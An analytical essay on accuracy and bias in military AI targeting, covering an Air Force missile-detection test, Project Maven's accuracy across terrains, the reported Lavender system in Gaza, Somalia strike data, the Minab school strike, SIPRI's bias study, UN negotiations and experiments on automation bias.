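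The best-known military accuracy figure comes from a test of an experimental algorithm, which Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in December 2021. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the algorithm first processed data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then switched to another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that the algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence level was 90 percent.

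The 90 percent was the algorithm's own confidence, not an accuracy rate measured by the Air Force. According to Defense One, the 25 percent score came from a test with a changed sensor and viewing angle, not from use in combat, though Military Times later wrote that the algorithm scored 25 percent "in real conditions". Simpson gave no sample size and did not specify whether the errors were missed missiles, false alarms or both.

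The overconfidence may matter more than the low accuracy. An operator who trusts the scores might set the threshold at 80 percent and expect at least eight in ten alarms to be correct. If every alarm in the new setting had a confidence of 90 percent but only a quarter were correct, all of them would still pass the threshold. Raising the threshold helps only if wrong detections tend to get lower scores than correct ones.

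The test is a clear example of dataset shift, in which the angle, the sensor and the number of objects all changed. Its targets were missiles, so it did not measure differences between groups of people. A similar failure could affect one group more than another if that group's clothes or vehicles were rare in the training images, but showing this would require a separate test.

### Project Maven in desert, jungle and snow

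The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and later extended it to satellite images and other data. Most of the public accuracy figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on the project in 2026. Some appear in her interview with The Wire China and others in reviews of the book, including Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026). Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an early figure, and Newswav's *We want to use it for everything* gives one on desert weather.

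| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week into the first combat trials | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower | The Wire China |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10 to 30% | The Wire China |
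| Changeable desert, such as western Iraq | Can fall below 30% | Newswav |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten wrong detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

None of these reports defines accuracy, so the figures are hard to compare. The first two rows could describe the same performance, even though they seem to contradict each other. If 100 people are in view and the software finds 80 of them but also mistakes 90 trees and rocks for people, it has found 80 percent of the people, but 53 percent of its detections are wrong. In Afghanistan the software did label trees as people and rocks as buildings.

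Ten wrong detections per square kilometre would add up to 5,000 over a district of 500 square kilometres. On the busiest day that Kraus reports, American staff passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help. For a list of that length to be any good, staff would have to reject nearly all of the false detections, but one officer described approving the software's conclusions in rapid succession.

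The causes of the drops in accuracy are fairly clear. In the Philippines, people stood against green jungle instead of dusty ground, and the objects were different too. In Ukraine, the software could not recognise objects in snow or tell working tanks from ones with their turrets blown off. The Americans collected satellite pictures of the Russian column outside Kyiv and had the suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover. A single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

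Retraining the software on more pictures could raise its reported accuracy on targets while leaving it poor at recognising the people and things an attacker is supposed to spare. An army has a strong reason to collect thousands of pictures of enemy tanks, but much less reason to collect as many of wheelchairs or ploughs.

Newer reports contain few numbers. The United States has gathered many images of Chinese ships since 2023. Manson told The Wire China that American software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that its accuracy at sea is still disappointing. A drop of spray on a boat's only camera can interfere with tracking. In March 2026 she said that target recognition had not yet succeeded on the autonomous drones she had studied (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*).

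### Differences between regions

The fall from 70 percent in Afghanistan to 30 percent in the Philippines is a difference between places, but it could still become unfair to people. If an army relied on the same software to spot bystanders in both countries, Filipinos would be at greater risk only because of the colour of the land behind them. But the figures do not show that the software treated one group of Filipinos worse than another, or that it would do worse on a Filipino than on an Afghan against the same background.

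Buildings may be a more direct source of regional bias, since their style is part of a local culture. Blanchard and Bruun give a hypothetical example, without an error rate, of software that identifies buildings protected by the law of war but treats Western styles, such as those of churches, as typical of all civilian objects. It might then fail to recognise a place of worship elsewhere. To measure the bias, a tester would have to compare protected buildings from several regions in pictures of similar quality, taken in the same season and from the same angle. The Maven figures mix these differences together.

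### What heat and radar sensors change

Maven's inputs include infrared sensors and radar, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. A thermal camera records the heat a surface gives off, and radar records reflected radio waves, so neither shows skin colour as an ordinary photograph does. Bias caused by cameras exposing dark faces badly therefore has no close counterpart in these images.

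Thermal imaging can create other differences in who is detected. Thick or loose clothing hides body heat, and people stand out less against ground that is nearly as warm as they are. People who work outdoors on hot afternoons could be harder to detect than those who travel at night, whereas ordinary cameras usually have more trouble at night. The available evidence on thermal detectors is thin. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) cites a study in which pedestrian detectors that combined ordinary and thermal images generalised poorly because their training data were unbalanced. This suggests that such detectors may fail in conditions unlike their training data, but it doesn't identify a group that would be worse affected.

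Some causes of the civilian scandals are also absent when the target is an object. The hospital algorithm failed because it used past cost as a proxy for illness, and Amazon's tool learned from past hiring. People who label pictures of tanks can usually agree on what a tank is, and their labels don't reflect a history of discrimination. The problem of bad labels returns with labels such as "fighter" or "hostile vehicle", which depend on what someone is doing and why.

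Errors in recognising objects can also fall mostly on one group of people, if that group owns most of the objects mistaken for targets. Suppose software learns to recognise rocket launchers partly from long tubes on the back of a pickup truck. Its false alarms would fall on people who carry pipes in pickups, most of whom might be farmers or builders from one community. A test that counted only trucks would not show whether the errors fell mostly on that community.

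Commanders will also accept more errors in some settings than in others. Manson says that American planners expect to tolerate more risk at sea than on land, reasoning that civilian boats would have had time to leave a declared war zone. Any fishing crews that could not leave, or never heard the warning, would be at risk from the errors this policy allows.

### Posture, clothing and farm tools

Audits of hiring or lending seldom cover some of the likeliest causes of unequal errors in war. Posture is the best studied of these. Khoshkdahan and colleagues ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors more often missed people who stood with their legs together, held their arms straight or appeared from the side. Hiding the legs impaired detection more than hiding the head. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, hiding a knee or ankle raised the miss rate by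 about 30 percentage points for one detector and by about 9 for the best one.

Long robes and a drone's overhead view both hide the legs. A wheelchair changes the outline of the lower body and may cover part of it. These are reasons to expect detectors to overlook people in robes or wheelchairs more often, but Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested neither group. Li and colleagues left disability out because annotators could not identify it reliably in pictures from car cameras. For the same reason, an army that wanted to measure how often its detectors miss disabled people would have to film people whose disabilities it already knew, rather than label its existing drone footage.

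Farm tools could cause the opposite error, because a hoe can look like a rifle. If software wrongly labelled 2 percent of people with long tools as armed and 0.2 percent of everyone else (both rates are invented), it would mislabel about ten of 500 farmers using long tools and one of 500 other villagers. The software would be equally accurate for men and women carrying the same tool, but if men did most of the field work, they would receive most of the false labels.

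The law of war also protects wounded or surrendering fighters, even though they may still wear a uniform. Maven's trouble with wrecked tanks in Ukraine shows that software can recognise a kind of object without recognising that it is no longer a threat. A test set of only active soldiers and ordinary civilians would not show whether the software makes the same mistake with people.

### No published error rates by group

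No military appears to have published error rates for target recognition by sex, age, ethnicity or disability, though some armed forces have made commitments that seem to call for such figures. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American promise to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" and a British statement that discriminatory outcomes are a particular concern in military AI. Outsiders cannot check whether either country has acted on this in target recognition. According to Kraus, Maven has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests for years. The lack of published error rates does not show whether the systems are biased or fair.

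Even overall comparisons with people are rare. In a report on testing AI for the US Air Force, the National Academies write that users will always compare such a system with performance before AI. But Manson found that Maven's team struggled to make this comparison because it had no baseline for human analysts. In one set of tests, analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly about 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. A comparison by group would need both accuracy rates for each group, since software that misses many children might still miss fewer than a tired analyst does.

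The number of images needed would not be a serious obstacle. If a detector misses about a quarter of the people in one group, roughly 1,200 independent sightings per group would reveal a 5-percentage-point difference in miss rates between that group and another about 80% of the time. An army could film volunteers of different sizes, in local clothing, with farm tools and in wheelchairs, from the heights and with the sensors it uses in operations. It would then have to report both how often the software missed people in each group and how often it labelled them as armed, because a change that lowers one rate can raise the other.

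## Reports of AI-assisted strikes

No army has published a test of that kind, so most of what outsiders know about AI in targeting comes from reports on particular strikes. A good report can establish that an error happened and sometimes how, but seldom how often such errors happen, because only the army knows how many similar strikes it carried out. Reports almost never show whether errors affect one group more than another. Reporters also learn mostly about strikes that left survivors or troubled the soldiers involved.

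Armies hit the wrong people long before they used AI. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, recall that an American airstrike killed 42 staff and patients in an Afghan hospital in 2015, two years before Project Maven began. So when civilians die in a strike planned with AI, the AI may not be the cause.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of an automated target list is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and rated nearly everyone from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system had learned what known members had in common and looked for the same features in other people.

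The officers did not list the features Lavender used. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. If Lavender used features like the last two, the war would have raised the scores of innocent people, because bombing makes people move and, according to one officer, Palestinians change phones all the time in war.

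About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then told officers to treat the list almost as an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. In its reply to The Guardian, it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because the practices the six officers described may have differed from what the directives required.

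The denial about AI is harder to reconcile with what a senior officer said in public. In 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in May 2021 and stressed that people make the final decisions. The army might mean that Lavender is a different system. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them.

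The six officers also disagree about how long the practice lasted. One said the army stopped bombing junior militants on a large scale after a week or two, which would be about when it approved the list. Another said officers added tens of thousands of marked people to the tracking software a few weeks later. The number of people Israel killed because of Lavender is therefore unknown and could be far below 37,000.

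### What the 10 percent measures

The reported 10 percent error rate is the share of marked people who were not members. This means the positive predictive value was 90 percent, and it is not a false positive rate. If the error rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy, writes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians.

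The false positive rate would be only about 0.16 percent, or one civilian in 600. One of the SKYNET models had nearly the same rate, yet almost all of its flags would have been wrong, because couriers were so rare among Pakistani phone users. In Gaza, by contrast, the reported figures imply that at least 1.4 percent of residents were members of an armed group.

The main reason to doubt the 90 percent figure is that the checkers may have used a loose definition of "Hamas operative". Someone who had worked with the data science team said that the training data used the term loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers did the same, they would have counted a civil defence worker on the list as a correct identification. Sampling error is a smaller concern, since a random sample of 300 names would give the true share to within 3 or 4 points.

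The threshold also changed. On days without enough targets, one officer said, the army attacked people with lower ratings, and at times Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. A check at one threshold is weak evidence of the error rate among the names that a lower threshold adds. Suppose the staff sampled a list of 20,000 names, of which 10 percent were wrong, and a lower threshold then added 17,000 names, of which half were wrong. The full list would contain 10,500 errors, or 28 percent.

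### Familiar causes, different victims

Lavender, as the officers describe it, has the same basic flaw as the American hospital algorithm, which predicted patients' costs when the hospital wanted to find the sick ones. The Israeli army wanted to find fighters, but Lavender predicted who communicated like people on a list of Hamas members, some of whom did not fight. Either system could have passed a test that only compared its predictions with the label it was trained to predict. Someone who knew the hospital case would have had good reason to ask who was in Lavender's training data.

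But the hospital case would not have shown who the victims would be. According to the officers, Lavender wrongly marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people with the same name and nickname as a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. The officer who described the 20-second check said that most errors came from phones that militants had passed on, for example to a son or an older brother. A hospital or a bank can also mix up two people's records, but hiring audits and studies of credit scores do not usually look for this kind of error.

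Even if Lavender had made no errors, the army's rules would still have permitted most of the same civilian deaths. According to two of the officers, the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, usually by bombing the family home at night. If one target in ten was the wrong person, ten strikes would kill one misidentified civilian, and the rule would permit them to kill another 150 to 200 people. Those figures are upper limits, and the officers said that the number allowed per strike changed over time and was five at one point.

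This also means that the people at risk of being misidentified are not the same group as the people at risk of dying. Another officer said that most of the people killed in such strikes were women and children. A comparison of Lavender's error rates for men and women could not have revealed this, because those women and children were not on the list.

### Men as presumed fighters

The officers said that the only human check on suspected junior militants was whether the target was a man, which one of them could tell from the voice. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women members, so it treated any woman on the list as a mistake. A person therefore had to be male to be treated as a fighter, but Lavender also had to mark him first. The model cannot have strictly filtered by sex, or there would have been no women for the officers to remove.

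If the army's assumption was right, the check removed some errors and left the rest, so men on the list were in the same position as they would have been without it. The check was unfair because only women who were on the list by mistake got a second chance. If adult men are about a quarter of Gaza's residents and all 3,700 of the hypothetical errors were men, about one civilian man in 150 was on the final list by mistake, and no women were.

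One officer said that Lavender also marked some minors, because militants were usually over 17 but the system did not require this. A voice check would catch few of these boys.

The United States had earlier used sex and age to decide whom to count as a civilian after a strike, in the Obama-era practice that Shoker describes. It did not use that practice to choose targets, and there is no evidence that Israel copied it. Both the American count and the Israeli check hide mistakes about men. If a strike killed four civilian men, three women and three children, the American count would record six civilian deaths. The Israeli check would have stopped a strike aimed at one of the women, but not at one of the men.

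Records can also hide mistakes about everyone else. In 2016 American forces bombed what they believed were three Islamic State staging areas near Tokhar in northern Syria and reported killing 85 fighters. An investigation by Azmat Khan, reproduced in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, found that they had hit houses. If an army used such a report to label the dead in a future model's training data, it would train the model to classify villagers as fighters.

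### A car near Barisha

In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Nearby, three men were driving home from work at an olive press. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two of the men, and the third, Barakat, a father of five, lost his right arm. The public learned of Maven's role only in 2026, from Manson's book.

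The American military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The error was to treat the men inside as a threat, and nothing in the account suggests that Maven made that judgement. A more accurate detector would also have found the vehicle. Without Maven, the observers might never have noticed it, so AI may have contributed to the deaths without making an error. The case is therefore a poor example of the failures found in civilian audits, which are usually cases where the software was wrong about someone.

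### Deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi wrote the article with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, and it also compares strikes in Somalia before and after Maven. Manson dates Maven's arrival at an airbase there to December 2017. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in Somalia since 2007, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after it. The counts appear in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike follow from them:

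| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The change from 1 in 7 to 1 in 5 could be chance. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear about a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

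Maven could have increased the number of strikes, since it was meant to find more targets faster. But Shabibi names several other changes that happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have produced more strikes, and the looser rules could also explain more deaths per strike.

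Shabibi acknowledges that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. *Maven's dawn* (2026), Airwars' version of the article, adds that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified. The headline is accurate about the sequence of events, but the comparison does not show that Maven caused the deaths. A better comparison would include a country where the rules loosened at the same time but Maven was not used.

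Shabibi's narrower claim is that no evidence supports advocates' assertion that Maven reduced harm. The figures support this claim, but they could not have shown a reduction anyway, because nobody knows how many people the same strikes would have killed without the software. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. Shabibi's article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

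The figures are not broken down by group, so they do not show whether Maven was worse at recognising some Somalis than others. A remark in the article bears more directly on fairness. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than more prominent wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. If the military tried out immature software in Somalia for that reason, Somalis bore more of the risk because of how little their deaths would cost the military. (The first models did learn from thousands of hours of Somali drone footage, so they may have been less inaccurate there than elsewhere.)

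### An army that does not know which strikes used AI

The military may not hold the records needed for a proper comparison. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Within weeks, a senior official praised AI for helping to identify targets in the series of strikes that included this one. A Pentagon report later confirmed that the strike had killed an adult man, and an Air Force general sent al-Rawi's family a letter of condolence, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, which recounts a report from The Independent.

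The military told reporters it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike that killed al-Rawi had relied on AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If that is true, the military cannot calculate an error rate for AI-assisted strikes, let alone a separate rate for each group of civilians.

Newer data may be worse, because US Africa Command stopped sharing its casualty estimates in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). Anyone repeating the Somali comparison for 2026 would have to rely on outside monitors.

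### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026). Neither the United States nor Israel claimed responsibility at first. Human Rights Watch (2026) called for a war crimes investigation and noted that the school stood on the edge of a Revolutionary Guard compound.

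A first American military inquiry has since found that American forces were probably responsible for the strike, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026). In May the head of US Central Command said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In September a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that an American Tomahawk missile had been aimed at the school and had killed at least 156 people, mostly children (summarised in *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, YAC News, 2026).

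If the missile was aimed at the school and was not a stray shot at the compound next door, somebody or something had entered the wrong building as a target. Shalev writes that the Americans had used an old map. Another newsletter writer, benvanroo, in *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, attributes the strike to intelligence from before the building, once a military site, became a girls' school. Outdated intelligence is a plausible explanation, especially as planners had probably prepared the first morning's targets well before the war, but neither newsletter is strong evidence for it.

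The full American findings were still secret in July, when members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had also delayed a separate intelligence review (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

Whether AI played a part is unresolved. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, so it probably had some role in this one. But "supported" could mean that the software proposed the school as a target, or only that it displayed one people had chosen years earlier. Some commentators suspected that Claude Gov, the AI company Anthropic's model for defence work, was involved. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, replied that the problem was the Pentagon's deeply flawed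 process for selecting targets, not whether it had used AI.

Benvanroo goes further and blames the human intelligence pipeline instead of the AI. That distinction is not entirely clear, because software that draws on an old database can turn a clerk's mistake into a target before anyone can check it. Critics raised a similar worry about speed at a hearing in Washington in September (Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). But software that compared every old entry with recent satellite pictures might have detected the school.

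### Stale data and errors that fall on a group

A stale record can put anyone in danger, whereas a bad label endangers whoever resembles the people it wrongly includes. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether fresh data would have prevented the error:

| Reported error | Would fresh data have prevented it? | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's old phone now belongs to a relative | Yes | Mainly men and boys, because the voice check spares women |
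| A rescue worker communicates like people whom the training data label as militants | No | People in that occupation |
| A civilian has the same name and nickname as a militant | No | Namesakes |
| A school occupies a former military building, if that is what happened in Minab | Yes | Whoever uses the building |
| A car passes close to a raid | No | Whoever drives by |

Most of the people killed in Minab were children because the former military building had become a school. If it had become a clinic, a strike based on the same outdated record would have killed patients. The children's deaths therefore do not by themselves make the strike a fairness failure in the sense used in civilian audits. To show that such errors fall unfairly on children, an investigator would need to compare how often target lists still contain former military buildings that are now schools with how often they contain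 ones that are now warehouses or offices.

Stale data can still produce unequal errors. Records go out of date faster for people who often move or share phones, and an army may update its maps of one region more often than another's. These seemingly neutral data problems could put poor or displaced people at greater risk, much as thin credit files make scores less reliable for some borrowers. The reports on Lavender suggest this could have happened in Gaza, where the war displaced almost the whole population, but they contain no error rates for people who had moved and people who had not.

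## The argument from civilian failures to military ones, and its critics

Since reports of strikes seldom show whether errors fall on a particular group, people who warn of bias in military AI rely mostly on an argument from civilian evidence:

1. Civilian failures have general causes, namely skewed data, proxy labels and people who defer to the machine.
2. The same causes are present in military and border systems.
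3. Nothing in those settings removes them.
4. So we should expect similar failures there.

Bode (2024) makes the inference from civilian failures to military ones most directly in *Falling under the radar*, an article on the law blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). She draws on civilian research because armies increasingly work with civilian technology companies and both use the same techniques, which "will therefore be subject to similar concerns regarding bias". Bruun and Bo, and separately Bode and Bhila, make similar arguments on the same blog, but none of them predicts an error rate.

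Acheson goes further, warning that a weapon's bias might be deliberate, because someone could program it to attack people with certain "markers". The civilian record is little help in predicting this. Amazon did not want its hiring tool to mark down women, so that case is a poor guide to an army that would consider attacking a particular group a success.

### What fifteen experts can establish

Bruun and Bo's article summarises a longer study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. The researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed five experts and held a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025. At the workshop, 15 people from governments, civil society, industry, universities and the ICRC discussed hypothetical cases of attacks on people, attacks on objects and estimates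 of civilian injuries.

The study describes two pathways from bias to harm. One is *misidentification*, in which a system mistakes a protected person or object for a lawful target. Software that has learned to associate groups of armed young men with the enemy might flag men who are hunting or celebrating with gunfire. It might also classify shouting or a failure to respond as hostile when the person has a sensory or intellectual disability.

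The other pathway is *failure to identify*, in which a system overlooks protected people near a target. A system that estimates the number of civilians from phone activity, for example, will miss those without phones. War can make such errors more common even if the software stays the same. SIPRI cites an estimate that people with disabilities make up about 16 percent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 percent during conflict. Suppose a system overlooks 40 percent of disabled civilians and 10 percent of others (both rates are invented). Among 1,000 civilians, it would overlook 148 in peacetime and 190 in wartime, so a commander relying on it would underestimate the harm of an attack more in wartime.

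One workshop case concerned a weapon that circles over an area searching for people to attack, but spares anyone with their arms above their head. Several participants objected that gestures of surrender differ between cultures. Examples of surrender are also rare in training data. An audit of hiring or credit software would not have revealed this problem, so predictions based on civilian failures may miss some military failures as well as being wrong about others.

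Experts who know how targeting works can identify plausible errors, explain which legal duties those errors involve and tell a tester what to look for, but they cannot establish from hypothetical cases how often the errors happen. Their judgement is also not fully independent of the civilian evidence, because SIPRI's literature review includes *Gender Shades* and other civilian work on bias. Treating the workshop as separate confirmation that civilian failures carry over would therefore count some of the same evidence twice.

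### Governments at the UN

In 2021, states negotiating over autonomous weapons at the UN disagreed about a proposed reference to "social biases, including gender and racial bias". According to The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021), some opponents said more research was needed to establish whether AI systems were biased at all.

By 2024 several governments were making this point. SIPRI quotes a joint paper by Austria, Belgium, Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico, Panama and Uruguay, which warned that "data-based systems reproduce existing inequalities". The Global Observatory's article uses the same phrase before discussing a program for predicting reoffending, so the governments were apparently arguing from civilian failures too.

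GGE on LAWS's provisional *Rolling text* (December 2025) includes measures against "unintended bias" and automation bias (undue trust in a machine). It also calls for restricting autonomous weapons to military objects. Bode and Bhila had criticised the term "unintended bias" in an earlier UN report, because a purely technical understanding of bias obscures its harm to particular groups.

In September 2026 Human Rights Watch urged governments to keep the references to bias, and the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, according to a UN transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed and that the text was not yet public. Türkiye said for the record that the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, according to another UN transcript. These negotiations show that many governments take the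 risk seriously, but governments can support language on bias without having tested any weapons for it.

### Shared causes and military objects

There is good evidence that the causes of civilian failures are general. A misleading label can distort any system that learns from it, whether the label is a patient's past costs or a list of suspected militants. Bode's point about shared techniques is weaker. Cognitec and Idemia both sell software that searches police databases for faces, but when the National Physical Laboratory tested them, Cognitec's software had large gaps between groups and Idemia's had none at suitable thresholds. We learn much less from knowing that two systems both use machine learning than from knowing what data and labels their developers used.

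Critics can also object that many military targets are objects, such as tanks, which people can label without prejudice. SIPRI's workshop distinguished objects that are military objectives by nature, such as a weapons store, from those that are objectives only because of their use, such as a house serving as a temporary command centre. To recognise the house as an objective, software would probably have to interpret the movements of people around it, and it might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

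The objection therefore holds for a tank in an empty desert, but not for systems that infer a person's status from behaviour. Bruun and Bo themselves consider the risk of harm from bias low when the targets are clearly identifiable military objects and no civilians are nearby. In Lavender's case, the reported use of civil defence workers as examples of militants suggests that a familiar cause of civilian failures was present in a real targeting system. The argument is much stronger for target lists than for missile detectors, so "military AI" is too broad a category for it.

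### Whether armies remove the causes

Wanting a system to be accurate overall does not ensure that it is accurate for everyone, especially when a group is small or its records are poor. Armed forces have strong reasons to want accuracy, since a missile fired at a farmer by mistake is wasted and leaves the intended fighter alive. But companies in the civilian cases wanted accuracy too. A lender loses money when it misjudges a borrower, yet VantageScore separated good and bad risks less well among minority applicants.

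An army also has more incentive to correct some errors than others. SIPRI mentions that a weapon trained only on images of male combatants might fail to recognise women who fight. The army would want to correct that error, because those women could shoot at its soldiers. Overlooking a wheelchair user near a target does the attacker much less harm, unless commanders, courts or the public hold it to account.

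A better answer to the argument is that militaries can test for such failures. The US Air Force found that its missile-detecting algorithm failed when testers changed the sensor and the angle, so military tests can find serious weaknesses. An army could test for differences in performance between groups in the same way, and some may do so in secret. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, though SIPRI could not tell how widely other states share that attitude.

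Stop Killer Robots, a campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, doubts in its statement *Box IV* (2026) that realistic simulations can reliably test complex weapons of this kind. That may be too sweeping, but a simulation contains only the conditions its designers thought to include, and they may not have thought of deception or an unfamiliar gesture of surrender.

The claim that *nothing* removes the causes of bias is therefore too strong. Outsiders know only that no army has published evidence of having removed them. It follows from this weaker premise that we cannot rule out a failure in any given system, but not that we should expect one. Whether this is enough to restrict a weapon depends on who has to prove what. A campaigner may say that the army must show its weapon is safe, while an officer may reply that nobody demands such proof from the soldiers the weapon would replace.

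### The comparison with soldiers and officers

The officer has a point, since Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too and British border officers often mistake children for adults. If soldiers misidentify civilians from one group 20 percentage points more often than others, software with a gap of 10 points could be an improvement. Bruun and Bo acknowledge that people in armed forces made biased decisions with terrible consequences long before AI.

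People can also do harm by distrusting a machine. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

Bode replies that it makes little sense to ask whether AI is better than human judgement, because human choices shape an AI system at every stage. They do, but soldiers with software might still make fewer biased errors than soldiers without it. Bruun and Bo's reply about speed and scale is more convincing. Suppose analysts approve 50 targets a month and 10 percent are wrong. They make five mistakes. If software lets them approve 500 targets and only 6 percent are wrong, they make 30. The error rate has fallen, but six times as many people or places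 are attacked by mistake. But if the army would have attacked 500 targets anyway, the software has prevented 20 mistakes.

A single model can also repeat the same bias in every unit that uses it, whereas analysts' prejudices may differ. Analysts may also adopt the bias themselves, and Bode and Bhila cite research suggesting that people may keep a bias they learned from an AI system after they stop using it. A useful comparison would therefore measure soldiers' errors before, during and after use of the software, separately for each group of civilians, but no army appears to have published one.

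### Do trained users defer less?

Users who check a machine's advice carefully may catch its biased errors. The best evidence on this for military decisions comes from two linked experiments. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's.

After five practice rounds, each person saw ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion and the person could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

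How readily people followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore be worse than none, although changing an answer is often sensible. People got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right on average, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

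Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point. They compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. To measure automation bias, they looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer:

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
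| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

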